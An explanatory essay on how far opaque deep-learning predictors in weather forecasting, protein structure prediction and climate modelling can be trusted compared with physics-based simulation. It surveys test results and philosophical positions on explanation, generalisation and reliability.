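# How far unexplained deep-learning predictions can be trusted, compared with physics-based simulation

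## Two ways to predict, and the question between them

Computer predictions in the natural sciences come from two kinds of program. A mechanistic simulation computes an outcome from equations or rules meant to represent the processes that produce it, such as the motion of air under pressure or the forces between atoms. A learned predictor is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Its rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from fitting the parameters to examples, not from a person writing it down. "Deep learning" means this kind of fitting in networks with many layers.

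In the past few years, deep-learning models have matched or overtaken physics-based simulation at forecasting the weather and predicting protein shapes, two fields where people had already spent about half a century on the physics. The networks' success is much clearer than the reasons for it, and this matters most when someone wants a prediction for a case unlike those the network has already predicted well.

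### Forecasting the weather

A weather simulation starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere on a grid. It uses the equations of motion to calculate how wind, pressure, temperature and moisture will change over a short interval, updates every grid cell, and repeats until it reaches the forecast time. The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried this during the First World War and got pressure changes about a hundred times too large, mainly because his starting data were inaccurate and unbalanced. The method itself was sound, and forecasters today still integrate the equations in essentially the same way.

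The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading models. It solves the equations directly for anything larger than a grid cell. It represents smaller processes, such as clouds and turbulence, with parameterisations, which are simplified formulas based on assumptions about the net effect of those processes on temperature, moisture or wind. According to ECMWF, the model has a 9-kilometre grid with 137 vertical levels and runs 51 forecasts in parallel. Together these forecasts form an ensemble, and their spread is meant to express uncertainty.

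The people who run a physics-based model like this can say in advance where its errors will come from. ECMWF's *Modelling and Prediction* lists an inexactly known initial state in a chaotic atmosphere, numerical equations that represent the physics imperfectly, and simplified small-scale processes. Individual errors can still be hard to trace, since all of these might contribute to a misplaced storm. But a forecaster who knows that the cloud formula is an approximation can at least consider whether it suits today's clouds.

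GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, contains none of those equations. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained it on records of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2017. It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. During training, the program repeatedly makes a prediction for a date in the archive, measures the squared difference between the prediction and the archived state, and adjusts all 36.7 million parameters slightly to shrink that difference. GraphCast makes longer forecasts by using its own predictions as input. On data from 2018, which the team had kept out of training, its forecasts were significantly more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. A ten-day forecast took under a minute on one chip.

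The archive, ERA5, is partly a product of simulation, so a network trained on it learns partly from a physics model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a later weather network, explains that ECMWF made the archive by running a 2016 version of its physics model over past decades and combining observations with earlier forecasts into a complete map of the weather for every hour.

ECMWF's learned model, the AIFS, went into full operation beside its physics model on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a defect in an earlier version. Some forecasts contained negative rainfall, and in places the rain from convection exceeded the total rain. The equations of a traditional model keep such quantities within bounds, but nothing in the network did. The team added a final layer that turns negative values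 into zero and computes convective rain as a fraction of the total, which also improved the rain forecasts. They could find this fault by inspecting the output because negative rain is impossible. Inspecting the output would not reveal an error such as a forecast of 10 millimetres where 40 will fall, because 10 millimetres is a plausible amount.

### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the chain's sequence costs cents, but determining its shape by experiment takes months or years. A simulation would calculate the forces between the atoms, move every atom a tiny distance, and repeat until the chain settles. Each step has to be around a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about a trillion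 steps.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons besides the computation required that physics-based simulation is difficult. A protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and sufficiently accurate models of the physics are hard to produce. According to *Starting at Go*, an account of how machine learning came to dominate the field, researchers had begun turning to statistical methods by around 2010, as it became evident that physics alone would fall short of atomic accuracy.

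The most useful statistical clue comes from evolution. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together across related proteins, even if they sit far apart along the chain. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's network for single proteins, relies heavily on this pattern. The program searches sequence databases for relatives of the target protein and aligns them. Then 48 processing blocks pass information back and forth between the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Many of the updates to the table work on triangles, because the distances among any three amino acids must be consistent for all the pairs to fit into one three-dimensional shape. A final module starts with every amino acid at the same point in space and moves and rotates each into place. The network then takes the result as input for further passes.

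DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 known protein structures and large databases of protein sequences of unknown structure, according to its announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020). The design draws on protein geometry and evolution, but the system explicitly calculates forces between atoms only at the end, to remove impossible bond geometry. Jumper and colleagues measured no improvement in accuracy from this step.

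A co-folding model predicts the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it, such as a candidate drug. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) found that one such model, AlphaFold 3, placed small molecules better than any group competing in a 2024 assessment, but that predictions of this type often fell short of experimental accuracy.

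### A success without an explanation

That assessment was a round of CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, which also provided the best evidence for AlphaFold 2. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994. In the survey talk *How is AI impacting science?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that one university group was already claiming at the time to have largely solved the problem. He presents the contest as a guard against modellers who pick their best cases, even with good intentions.

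Every two years, CASP's organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just determined, or soon will, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequences and typically have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental structures. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that CASP targets are on average harder than a random recently solved structure. The hardest are the "free modelling" targets, which have no detectable resemblance to any protein of known structure.

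CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed within a threshold distance of their correct positions. A score of about 90 informally counts as competitive with experiment. Before DeepMind entered in 2018, winners typically scored between 30 and 50. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the free-modelling targets. Its median backbone error was 0.96 angstroms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 angstroms wide.

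The distance figure excludes the 5% of positions where the superimposed predicted and experimental backbones fit worst. It is the square root of the mean squared distance between the backbones over the remaining positions. The exclusion protects the score from flaws in the experimental structures, but Jumper and colleagues acknowledge that the excluded 5% will sometimes contain real modelling errors.

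The result has held in later rounds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report no significant gain for single proteins in 2024, probably because predictions already match experiments about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. For RNA, which has far fewer known structures, deep learning still did no better than older methods, and both did badly when no related structure was available. In a Xinhua news report, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) describe a Chinese team that took several first places at the seventeenth round in Rome by running several prediction engines side by side and selecting among their candidates.

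AlphaFold 2 lacks an explanation of success, meaning an account of how a predictor reaches right answers and where it should stop reaching them. The weather simulation has a partial explanation, because its builders know which formulas are approximations and what those formulas assume. AlphaFold 2 has a published design and a set of 93 million parameters, which Nielsen says is not a theory or explanation in the conventional sense.

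Jumper and colleagues examined the network's intermediate steps by training a separate read-out for each of its 48 blocks, which over four passes gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. After the first few blocks, the structures improved smoothly. One protein reached its final shape within a few layers, while a difficult one from the virus that causes Covid-19 went through repeated rearrangements before it settled. These structures show when an answer takes shape, but not where predictions start to fail. The limits identified so far are known from testing. For instance, accuracy drops substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences.

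This condition is usually called opacity, meaning that people cannot follow or interpret a method's steps well enough to see why it gives its result. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses a stricter definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that bear on whether it justifies a claim. Anyone with a model's parameters can inspect each one and rerun the arithmetic, but in general nobody can translate that arithmetic into statements about proteins or weather.

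### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of cases that supplied the training examples. Call it $P$. Fitting a network means looking for a function $\hat{f}$ with a small average error over $P$, a quantity that Duede writes as the risk

$$R_P(\hat{f}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(\hat{f}(x), y)]$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ the right output and $L$ the penalty for a wrong one. A good score on fresh cases drawn at random from $P$ is evidence that this average is low. An unfamiliar case is one unlike those in the training data; the technical literature says "out of distribution". Since $P$ gives such a case little weight or none, the network could be badly wrong about it while the average hardly moves.

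A new case can lie between known examples or beyond them, and the difference is easy to see when there is only one input. Someone who has measured how far a spring stretches under loads of 1 to 10 kilograms can estimate the stretch at 5.5 kilograms with some confidence, but not at 40, because the spring may have snapped under that load.

It is much harder to tell whether a new input lies between past examples or beyond them when the inputs have thousands of dimensions, let alone millions. A single atmospheric state in GraphCast consists of 235,680,480 values, and 39 years contain only about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals. Suppose "between" means that a new state is a weighted average of old ones. All the averages of 57,000 points fit inside a slice with fewer than 57,000 dimensions, out of more than 235 million, and tomorrow's weather will practically always lie at least slightly off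 that slice. Practically every forecast then counts as going beyond the data, so this definition can't be used to distinguish an ordinary rainy day from a record heatwave.

Real weather varies in far fewer ways than the raw count suggests, because neighbouring points have similar temperatures and winds. But someone still has to decide which similarities matter for this network, and that is partly guesswork without an explanation of why the network succeeds. Proteins pose the same problem. A new protein may have an unusual sequence but a common fold, or many known relatives but a new shape. Experiments that retrain a copy of AlphaFold with most fold types removed from the training data test only one kind of novelty.

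### What entitles anyone to rely on a given prediction?

Nielsen's example is AlphaFold. DeepMind ran it on catalogued protein sequences and, without any new experiments, released 215 million predicted structures, roughly a thousand times as many as experiments had produced. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, a joint project of DeepMind and the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI, now holds more than 260 million. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, count about 4.5 million users. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report on a larger atlas of 1.1 billion structures from another network, ESMFold2. The computational biologist Martin Steinegger told them that the biggest open question was how well the network does on proteins very different from known ones.

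A biologist who downloads one predicted structure wants to know how accurate it is for that protein. The 2020 contest result is a median over 87 protein domains (compact units of structure), all from proteins that experimenters had thought worth solving. AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score, which helps to the extent that the score remains reliable on unfamiliar proteins.

Accounts of how people use predictions differ. Several biologists told Nielsen that nobody would take a prediction as true on its own, though it can save months of work. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, writes that most scientists build on a predicted structure without first confirming it. By this account, drug discovery researchers run laboratory tests much later, and they test the candidate molecules. Both accounts may be accurate for different laboratories, but they imply very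 different degrees of reliance on predictions.

There are three main views of what would justify that reliance. The first is that reliability must rest on known mechanisms, so an unconfirmed prediction counts as scientific knowledge only if it follows from established theories, laws or mechanisms. The second is that a method deserves reliance if it has proved right often enough in fair tests, whether or not anyone can explain it. Duede defends the third, that predictions must be checked but don't have to be explained. On this view, scientists can treat an opaque network's output as a lead and justify their final claims by an experiment or proof that does not depend on how the network works.

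## The view that reliability must rest on known mechanisms

A method can give right answers a thousand times for reasons that stop applying in the next case. People who think reliability must rest on known mechanisms argue that past success cannot show when this will happen, but knowing why the method works sometimes can. For example, an engineer can calculate the load on a new bridge design because the laws of mechanics apply to it even if no one has built one like it.

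The physicist David Deutsch calls the range of cases that an explanation covers its "reach". He holds that explanations with a long reach are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change their details without spoiling the fit to what they explain. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) repeats his example of the seasons. A Greek myth attributed them to the goddess Demeter's sadness, but a different god or mood would have explained them equally well. The modern explanation derives the seasons by geometry from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and little in it can be adjusted except the angle. The same geometry implies that the southern hemisphere has summer during the northern winter, which someone who had only ever recorded the weather in Athens could have worked out from it.

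Elton argues that deep learning lacks this kind of reach because networks mostly interpolate between their training examples. A model from Elton's earlier work, trained on explosives and propellants, predicted that a sugar molecule would have a high explosive energy. Simulation is most valuable for things that nobody has made or measured yet, such as a new spacecraft, and Elton expects fitted patterns to fail in these cases.

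### What people can check in a simulation

People who build simulations distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks a model's results against the world for a stated use. A program that correctly solves the wrong equations will pass verification but fail validation. The stated use matters because a model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature well may be useless for predicting rainfall fifty years from now.

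When a simulation goes wrong, its builders also have a short list of places to look.

| Source of error | Typical failure | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | A model that assumes vertical forces in the air always balance misjudges the updraughts in intense storms | Compare with a model that uses fuller equations |
| Parameterisations | Conventional cloud formulas produce too much drizzle and too few downpours | Compare with observations, or with a finer simulation of the same process |
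| Numerical approximation | A sharp weather front spreads across several grid cells | Repeat the calculation on finer grids |
| Inputs | A storm forms in the wrong place because the starting winds were wrong | Vary the inputs within their measurement error |

The check on numerical approximation can produce an actual number. Suppose a program calculates the flow of heat through a wall on three grids, each twice as fine as the last, and gets 0.880, 0.970 and 0.9925. Call these results $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, and let $h$ be the spacing of the finest grid. Once a grid is fine enough, the error of a typical numerical method is close to a constant times a power of the spacing, so

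$$f_1 \approx f^* + C(4h)^p, \qquad f_2 \approx f^* + C(2h)^p, \qquad f_3 \approx f^* + Ch^p$$

where $f^*$ is the exact solution of the equations, $C$ is an unknown constant, and $p$ is the order of convergence, which describes how quickly the error shrinks. Subtracting neighbouring results removes $f^*$, and dividing one difference by the other removes $C$ and $h$:

$$\frac{f_2 - f_1}{f_3 - f_2} = 2^p = \frac{0.0900}{0.0225} = 4$$

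The order is therefore 2, and each halving of the spacing cuts the error to a quarter. Going from the second grid to the third removed three quarters of the second grid's error, so the quarter that remains is a third of the last improvement:

$$f^* \approx f_3 + \frac{f_3 - f_2}{2^p - 1} = 0.9925 + \frac{0.0225}{3} = 1.000$$

The result on the finest grid is about 0.0075 too low. Engineers call this technique Richardson extrapolation. It also helps verify the program. If the method's theoretical order is 2 but the three grids give 1, the program may contain a mistake, or the grids may still be too coarse. Three results always fit three unknowns, so a careful engineer would check the fit with a fourth grid, which should give about 0.998.

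All of this concerns only numerical error. If the equations leave out a draught through the wall, the results on finer grids will converge to 1.000 just as well, even though the real heat flow is 1.3.

Climate models are also less well behaved than this example, because changing the grid changes which processes the model calculates directly. Yuval and O'Gorman (2020), in *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling*, simulated a planet covered entirely by ocean. With grid points 12 kilometres apart, the model produced two bands of heavy tropical rain. At 96 kilometres, with nothing to represent the processes lost between points, it produced one much stronger band.

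Suppose three networks, each with twice as many parameters as the last, give 0.880, 0.970 and 0.9925 for an unfamiliar case. The same arithmetic gives 1.000, but there is no reason to think the right answer is near that value. Simulations on finer grids approach the exact solution of the equations, which does not depend on the grid. A larger network has more freedom to fit its training examples, but those examples provide little information about a case unlike them. As networks grow, their answers for such a case might settle on a wrong value or never settle. Researchers do measure how a network's error falls as the network grows, but usually as an average over cases like the training data.

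### Neural networks in place of cloud formulas

Nobody can yet check a prediction of the climate in 2100 against observations from that year, so any trust in it must rest partly on something else. Climate modelling is therefore a good test of the view that trust must rest on known mechanisms.

Climate models typically use grid cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide, while a cloud may be only a few hundred metres across. Convection, the rising of warm, moist air that forms many clouds, moves too much heat and water to leave out, so modellers usually approximate it with formulas called parameterisations. A cloud-resolving model instead calculates large convective clouds directly, on a grid of about 4 kilometres or less, but running one worldwide for a century would take far too much computing. Several groups have therefore trained neural networks on the output of cloud-resolving models and used these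 networks in climate models in place of the usual cloud formulas.

Kawamleh (2021), in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, argues that replacing conventional formulas with neural networks makes climate predictions less reliable. A conventional formula includes a physical claim that observers can test separately. For example, many models assumed that convection happens only where the air is unstable. When field measurements published in 1979 found less convection where instability was greater, scientists became less confident in the models that relied on this assumption. A network contains no such claim about clouds. The only evidence for it is how well its output fits the data, and Kawamleh thinks this evidence is weak. Scientists adjust parts of the cloud-resolving model to match observations, then adjust the network to match that model. A close fit might only show that the network has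 memorised how one model behaves in one climate.

One could object that modellers tune obscure quantities, such as those governing cloud droplets, and then judge the model on different ones, such as average temperature. Kawamleh replies that a network lacks this separation, because its makers train and judge it on the same quantities, temperatures and winds. This is a fair worry about tests in the training climate. But a test in a different climate is much better at telling memorising from learning, and Kawamleh's case depends mainly on such tests.

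In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018), Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine used a simulated ocean planet with a small cloud-resolving model inside every cell of the global grid. They trained a nine-layer network with about half a million parameters to predict heating, moistening, radiation and rain in each column of air from 94 inputs, including temperature, humidity and wind at different heights. One simulated year provided around 140 million examples. They then replaced the cloud-resolving model with the network and ran the climate model for five simulated years. The network did the same work about 20 times faster. It also closely reproduced the average climate and the heaviest rainfall, both of which a conventional cloud formula got wrong.

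Rasp and colleagues first tested the network on new conditions by changing the sea temperatures in a pattern that made parts of the tropics up to 3 K warmer than in training (a kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius). The network produced a realistic response, with average temperature errors in the lower atmosphere of less than 1 K. They then warmed the sea everywhere, in steps of 1 K up to 4 K. At 4 K the tropical rain band became blurred and unrealistic patterns of heating appeared near the surface. Kawamleh describes the network as coping up to 3 K and failing at 4 K, but the first result comes from the experiment with regional warming and the second from the one with global warming.

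Kawamleh lists three more studies as failures to generalise, but they are weaker evidence than the list suggests. Scher and Messori trained networks on short sets of chaotic equations, not on clouds. Yuval and O'Gorman used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, rather than a neural network. Their main experiments include no warmer climate, although they say, citing earlier work, that a learned scheme needs training data from both climates. They tested a different kind of novelty by leaving bands of latitude out of the training data. The forest's predictions became markedly worse in the missing middle latitudes but remained good in the missing tropical ones.

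O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, did find a failure in a warmer climate, again with a random forest. They trained it to imitate a conventional convection formula in a climate with an average surface temperature of 288 K, then applied it to one 6.5 K warmer. Its predictions of convective heating had no skill within about 25 degrees of the equator. A forest trained on both climates worked in both. A forest trained only on the warm climate also worked in both, because the middle latitudes of the warm planet resemble the tropics of the cooler one.

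Kawamleh attributes the failures to the networks' not representing the processes in clouds, but doesn't mention another network that Rasp and colleagues trained on half a year from the original climate and half a year from the climate 4 K warmer. This network worked in both climates and at the temperatures in between, although it represented cloud processes no more than the first network did. The failures are therefore better explained by the first network's inputs falling outside the range of its training data. A defender of mechanisms can reply that the data for the warmer climate had to come from a simulation that did represent clouds. This is true, so someone still needed to know the mechanism, but that knowledge did not have to be in the network.

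Later work supports this reading. Warm air can hold much more water vapour than cold air, so the absolute amount of vapour in a warmer climate rises beyond anything in the training data. Relative humidity, the amount as a fraction of the maximum, still lies mostly between 0 and 1. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) used relative humidity as an input to its networks and made similar substitutions for temperature and for the heat carried by evaporation. In *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025), the network learns suitable inputs itself. One part converts the temperature and moisture at each height into three new numbers, and training pushes two of them towards having the same distribution in the present and the warmer climate. Another part learns to predict cloud effects from those two numbers at all heights, using correct answers from the present climate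 only.

| Test | Method | Training climate | Warmer climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beucler and colleagues: squared error, 8 K warmer (lower is better) | Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| | Network, physics-based inputs | 169 | 422 |
| | Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Liu and O'Gorman: share of variation predicted, 4 K warmer (higher is better) | Network, raw inputs | 0.72 | 0.26 |
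| | Network, physics-based inputs | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| | Network, learned inputs | 0.75 | 0.53 |

With raw inputs, the network's error grew almost thirteenfold in the warmer climate, and linear regression, which can only fit straight-line relationships, was far more accurate. Physics-based inputs removed most of the extra error. Knowing something about the mechanism clearly helped, even though the networks were as opaque as before. Liu and O'Gorman then did slightly better without hand-chosen inputs, although hand-chosen inputs gave more consistent results across repeated training runs. Both teams tested their networks outside a running climate model, so errors couldn't build up from one step to the next.

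Physics-based inputs had less of an advantage when the test planet differed in geography rather than temperature. Beucler and colleagues also trained networks on the cold ocean planet and tested them on a cold planet with continents. Physics-based inputs reduced the error from 1,098 to 297. A standard statistical technique, which rescales the signals inside the network and randomly switches some of them off during training, reduced it to 258 without any physics. In the warmer climate, however, the same technique made the raw-input network worse.

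Learned cloud schemes now run in full climate models. In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) put one into the ICON climate model and got stable, accurate 20-year runs with prescribed sea temperatures. Their scheme mixes in the conventional formula when the network's confidence is low. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that a neural convection scheme made variation in rainfall more realistic. But Gavin (2026) writes in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on a blog by climate scientists, that such hybrids remain mostly experimental, partly because learned components break down or return nonsense more often than standard formulas do.

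The results are worse for networks that replace much more of the model. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned or partly learned models of the whole atmosphere, trained on data from 1979 to 2014. Given the observed sea temperatures up to 2024, they simulated the past climate about as well as a conventional model, although some underestimated the warming. When the sea was 2 K or 4 K warmer everywhere, their predictions diverged. The organisers excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs because it rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and learn when individual El Niño events (periodic warmings of the tropical Pacific) occurred.

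Gavin describes a similar shortcut. Networks trained on the weather record learn that the near future usually resembles the present, so when someone suddenly raises the sea temperature, the simulated air does not warm, although it would in a physics-based model.

Henn and colleagues point out that the warmer runs have no definitive right answer. Models that disagree cannot all be right, but the usual way to decide which are plausible is to compare them with physics-based models. The experiments of Rasp and colleagues have the same limit, since the network's failure consisted of departing from a simulation. These experiments are good evidence about how far the network's learned rule extends, but they do not show that the simulation is right about a warmer world.

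### The assumptions behind an error estimate

Kawamleh's case depends on how particular networks performed, so better networks could weaken it. Scorzato's argument in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) would apply even to a network with an excellent record.

The argument starts from the sources of error, which are the measurements, the model, any approximations in computing with it, and the fitting of its parameters. Some errors, such as the noise of a well-studied instrument, follow a known distribution and can be handled statistically. Others are systematic, such as the error from a wrong model. Estimating a systematic error requires an assumption about how the model might be wrong, however much data one has, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of observations and they disagree about the next case. The problem is easy to see in flexible networks,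 since one could add almost any prediction to the training data and some setting of the parameters would fit it.

Scorzato finds such assumptions behind all the usual ways of assessing a network. A test score estimates future error only if future cases resemble the test cases. Bayesian methods start from assumed probabilities for the parameter values, and the standard guarantee that data will eventually outweigh those assumptions doesn't hold when there are as many parameters as data points. Comparing several networks shows how much they disagree, but they may all share a mistaken design. Training another network to flag doubtful predictions means that people have to trust that network too.

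As Scorzato says, physics is in the same position in principle. Newton's laws passed more than two centuries of tests before anyone found conditions in which they fail. Physics and deep learning differ in how many assumptions they make and whether anyone can list them. Scorzato estimates that the assumptions of a typical scientific model, including the background science it relies on, can be written in 100 to 10,000 characters. Many other models share that background science, so a mistake in it would probably show up elsewhere. With a neural network, nobody knows which details of the training affect the answer, so a complete list has to include the training data and the starting value of every parameter (93 million in AlphaFold 2).

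Scientists can usually state the limits of a traditional model as ranges of measurable quantities, such as temperature or speed, and decline to predict outside them. People who use a neural network seldom know which features it relies on, so they can't set its limits in the same way.

Scorzato concludes that interpretability is a precondition for assessing reliability. Interpretability here means understanding a model's assumptions, not following every step of its calculation. Nobody can follow the millions of operations in a large simulation either, but Scorzato thinks this does no harm because a few equations determine them all. In a revised version of the paper, Scorzato more cautiously calls interpretability a precondition for a "plausible assessment" of reliability. Scorzato exempts predictions that someone will check independently, such as those of protein structures.

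It is hard to dispute that every error estimate needs assumptions, but less clear that they have to be about the model's internal workings. For example, we could assume that next week's weather will be much like the weather of the past forty years. That assumption is short and easy to understand, and if it is true, a network's past error rate is a good guide to next week. Scorzato's best reply is that the weather has to be alike in the respects that matter to this network, and nobody knows what those are. This reply is strong for unfamiliar cases but much weaker for ordinary ones, where past cases resemble the new one in nearly every respect that anyone can measure.

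Scorzato also chose examples that favour traditional models. They include textbook theories such as the standard model of particle physics, which have few adjustable parts, whereas climate and weather simulations contain many approximate formulas, some tuned to past data.

### An error bound or a list of suspects?

Modellers could use grid refinement to estimate the numerical error at 0.0075 because results on finer grids approach a fixed value. No such procedure exists for a cloud formula. Its builders know what it assumes, but not how far real clouds will depart from that assumption in a climate nobody has observed. Kawamleh accepts that cloud parameterisations are the largest source of uncertainty in predictions of climate change. In 2001, modellers knew that clouds were a major source of uncertainty, but the United Nations' climate panel could not say whether changes in clouds would add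 to global warming or reduce it, let alone put a bound on the effect.

In this case, knowing the mechanism gave researchers a list of possible causes, which still helped them decide what to work on. Kawamleh describes how detailed cloud models then showed which processes compete in low clouds. By the panel's fifth report, clouds added to the warming in all the global models, and the panel judged this effect likely. A network's parameters give no comparable hint about which part to improve.

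People can also identify where a learned predictor might fail by comparing new cases with its training data. O'Gorman and Dwyer looked for the latitude at which the warm climate became hotter than anywhere in the training climate. Surface temperatures gave 19 degrees and temperatures higher up gave 24, close to the 25 degrees or so at which the random forest failed. They needed to know that temperature matters for convection, but not how the forest combined its inputs. This case was easy because there were few kinds of input and temperature was an obvious one to check. It is much harder to know which comparison to make for a new protein.

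Physical laws rule out some results, such as the negative rainfall in ECMWF's machine-learning forecasts, but a prediction can obey them and still be badly wrong. Beucler and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network obeyed conservation laws almost exactly but made large errors in a climate 4 K warmer.

Deutsch's idea about reach is awkward for simulations as well. The explanation of the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary, but a cloud formula with several tunable numbers is fairly easy to vary, so by Deutsch's standard it shouldn't reach very far. Elton acknowledges that nobody has yet formalized "hard to vary", so it is difficult to say how far a model that combines firm laws with adjustable formulas should reach. The laws of motion in a climate model will hold in 2100, but its cloud formulas may not, and the predicted warming depends on both.

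Protein structure is the harder case for this view. The forces between atoms are a known mechanism, but AlphaFold 2, which is not a simulation of those forces, came close to experimental accuracy. A biologist who accepted only structures calculated from known forces would have to reject its predictions, and would have no simulation of similar accuracy to use instead.

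## The view that a record of success is enough

People who think a record of success is enough see no reason for biologists to stop using the protein structures AlphaFold predicts. They point out that scientists already rely on simulations largely because of past success, since nobody fully understands a large simulation either.

### Opacity in simulations

Philosophers described simulations as opaque before deep learning became common in science. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined the term with simulations in mind, and the definition fits any program with more steps than a person could check. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, gives the example of ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN. The full simulation of its collisions and detector can involve about a million lines of code, which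 may compile to a hundred times as many machine instructions. A global climate model has several million lines, according to Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*.

Scorzato answered that a few equations determine all the steps. But large simulations also contain parts that do not follow from equations. Some components of the ATLAS detector simulation are functions with free parameters, which physicists fit to measured data because they lack detailed information about the detector's materials. Climate modellers likewise "tune" their models by adjusting uncertain numbers until the output matches observations. The match is then weak evidence that the model's physics is right, just as a network's fit to its training data is weak evidence of how it will perform on new cases.

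Tuning also makes errors hard to trace. Suppose the clouds in a climate model reflect 3 watts per square metre too little sunlight, and the modellers compensate by making the sea ice too bright, so that the average temperature comes out right. If someone later installs a perfect cloud formula, the simulated planet will reflect 3 watts too much and become too cold. The new formula will look like the cause, although the error is in the ice.

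In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that this kind of problem makes it extremely difficult or even impossible to understand a complex climate model analytically. They call the condition confirmation holism, meaning that a test bears on the whole model and not on any one part. In *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard (2018) adds that parameterisation, tuning and kludging (adding improvised fixes) are to some extent inevitable and gradually break down the separation between a model's parts.

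*Fixing High-ECS Models* applies the argument to some recent climate models that gave implausible values for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It asks whether modellers can still find the cause and repair the models piece by piece. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, is more optimistic, because scientists do diagnose errors in climate models despite their complexity. O'Loughlin suggests that they write down which errors they expect and build up an "error repertoire" for later use. If O'Loughlin is right, "impossible" is too strong, but the modellers' success depends on experience of how their models behave as well as on the equations.

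Scientists cannot always tell why a simulation disagrees with observations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes how the Event Horizon Telescope team compared simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy with eleven facts drawn from observations. None of the standard simulations agreed with all eleven. Six simulations with altered assumptions did at first, but each failed at least one comparison when the team ran them for longer. The team could not tell which of the usual causes was responsible: incomplete physics, a wrong measurement, a misapplied measurement or faulty numerical methods.

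In a chapter written with Florian Boge, Grünke still sees a difference between the opacity of simulations and that of neural networks. They imagine an intelligence with unlimited computing power that works through every line of a program. It could understand a simulation this way, so simulations are opaque only because people are limited. But it might follow all of a neural network's arithmetic and still not know what the network had learned about its subject. The difference is real but of little help to scientists, who trust large simulations even though they don't have unlimited computing power.

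John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, made a similar comparison at the 2026 Lindau Nobel Laureate Meeting. *AI Is Changing Science, but Nobel Laureates Say Trust Still Comes From Old-Fashioned Testing* (Mihai, 2026) reports his argument that simulations also give predictions without a simple explanation, and that crystallographers may find the conditions that make a protein crystallise without fully understanding why they work. In Jumper's view, trust starts with testing, and users need to know what was in the training data, what the developers held back, and whether the test cases resemble the problems scientists will use the model on. He also recommended testing on future data, because people train a network on past data and then use it on later problems.

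### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) develop the idea that trust can rest on performance into a theory called computational reliabilism. They wrote it for simulations, but other philosophers have since applied it to neural networks. The theory builds on Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, someone is justified in believing a statement because of a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if the person doesn't follow its steps.

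Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make a good one tomorrow. A lucky good cup from an unreliable machine gives no such assurance. In general, a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one.

Goldman does not require people to know that the process they depend on is reliable, whereas Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting whatever checks a scientist uses to establish reliability. For instance, a simulation that needs random starting positions is untrustworthy if its random-number generator produces a pattern. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

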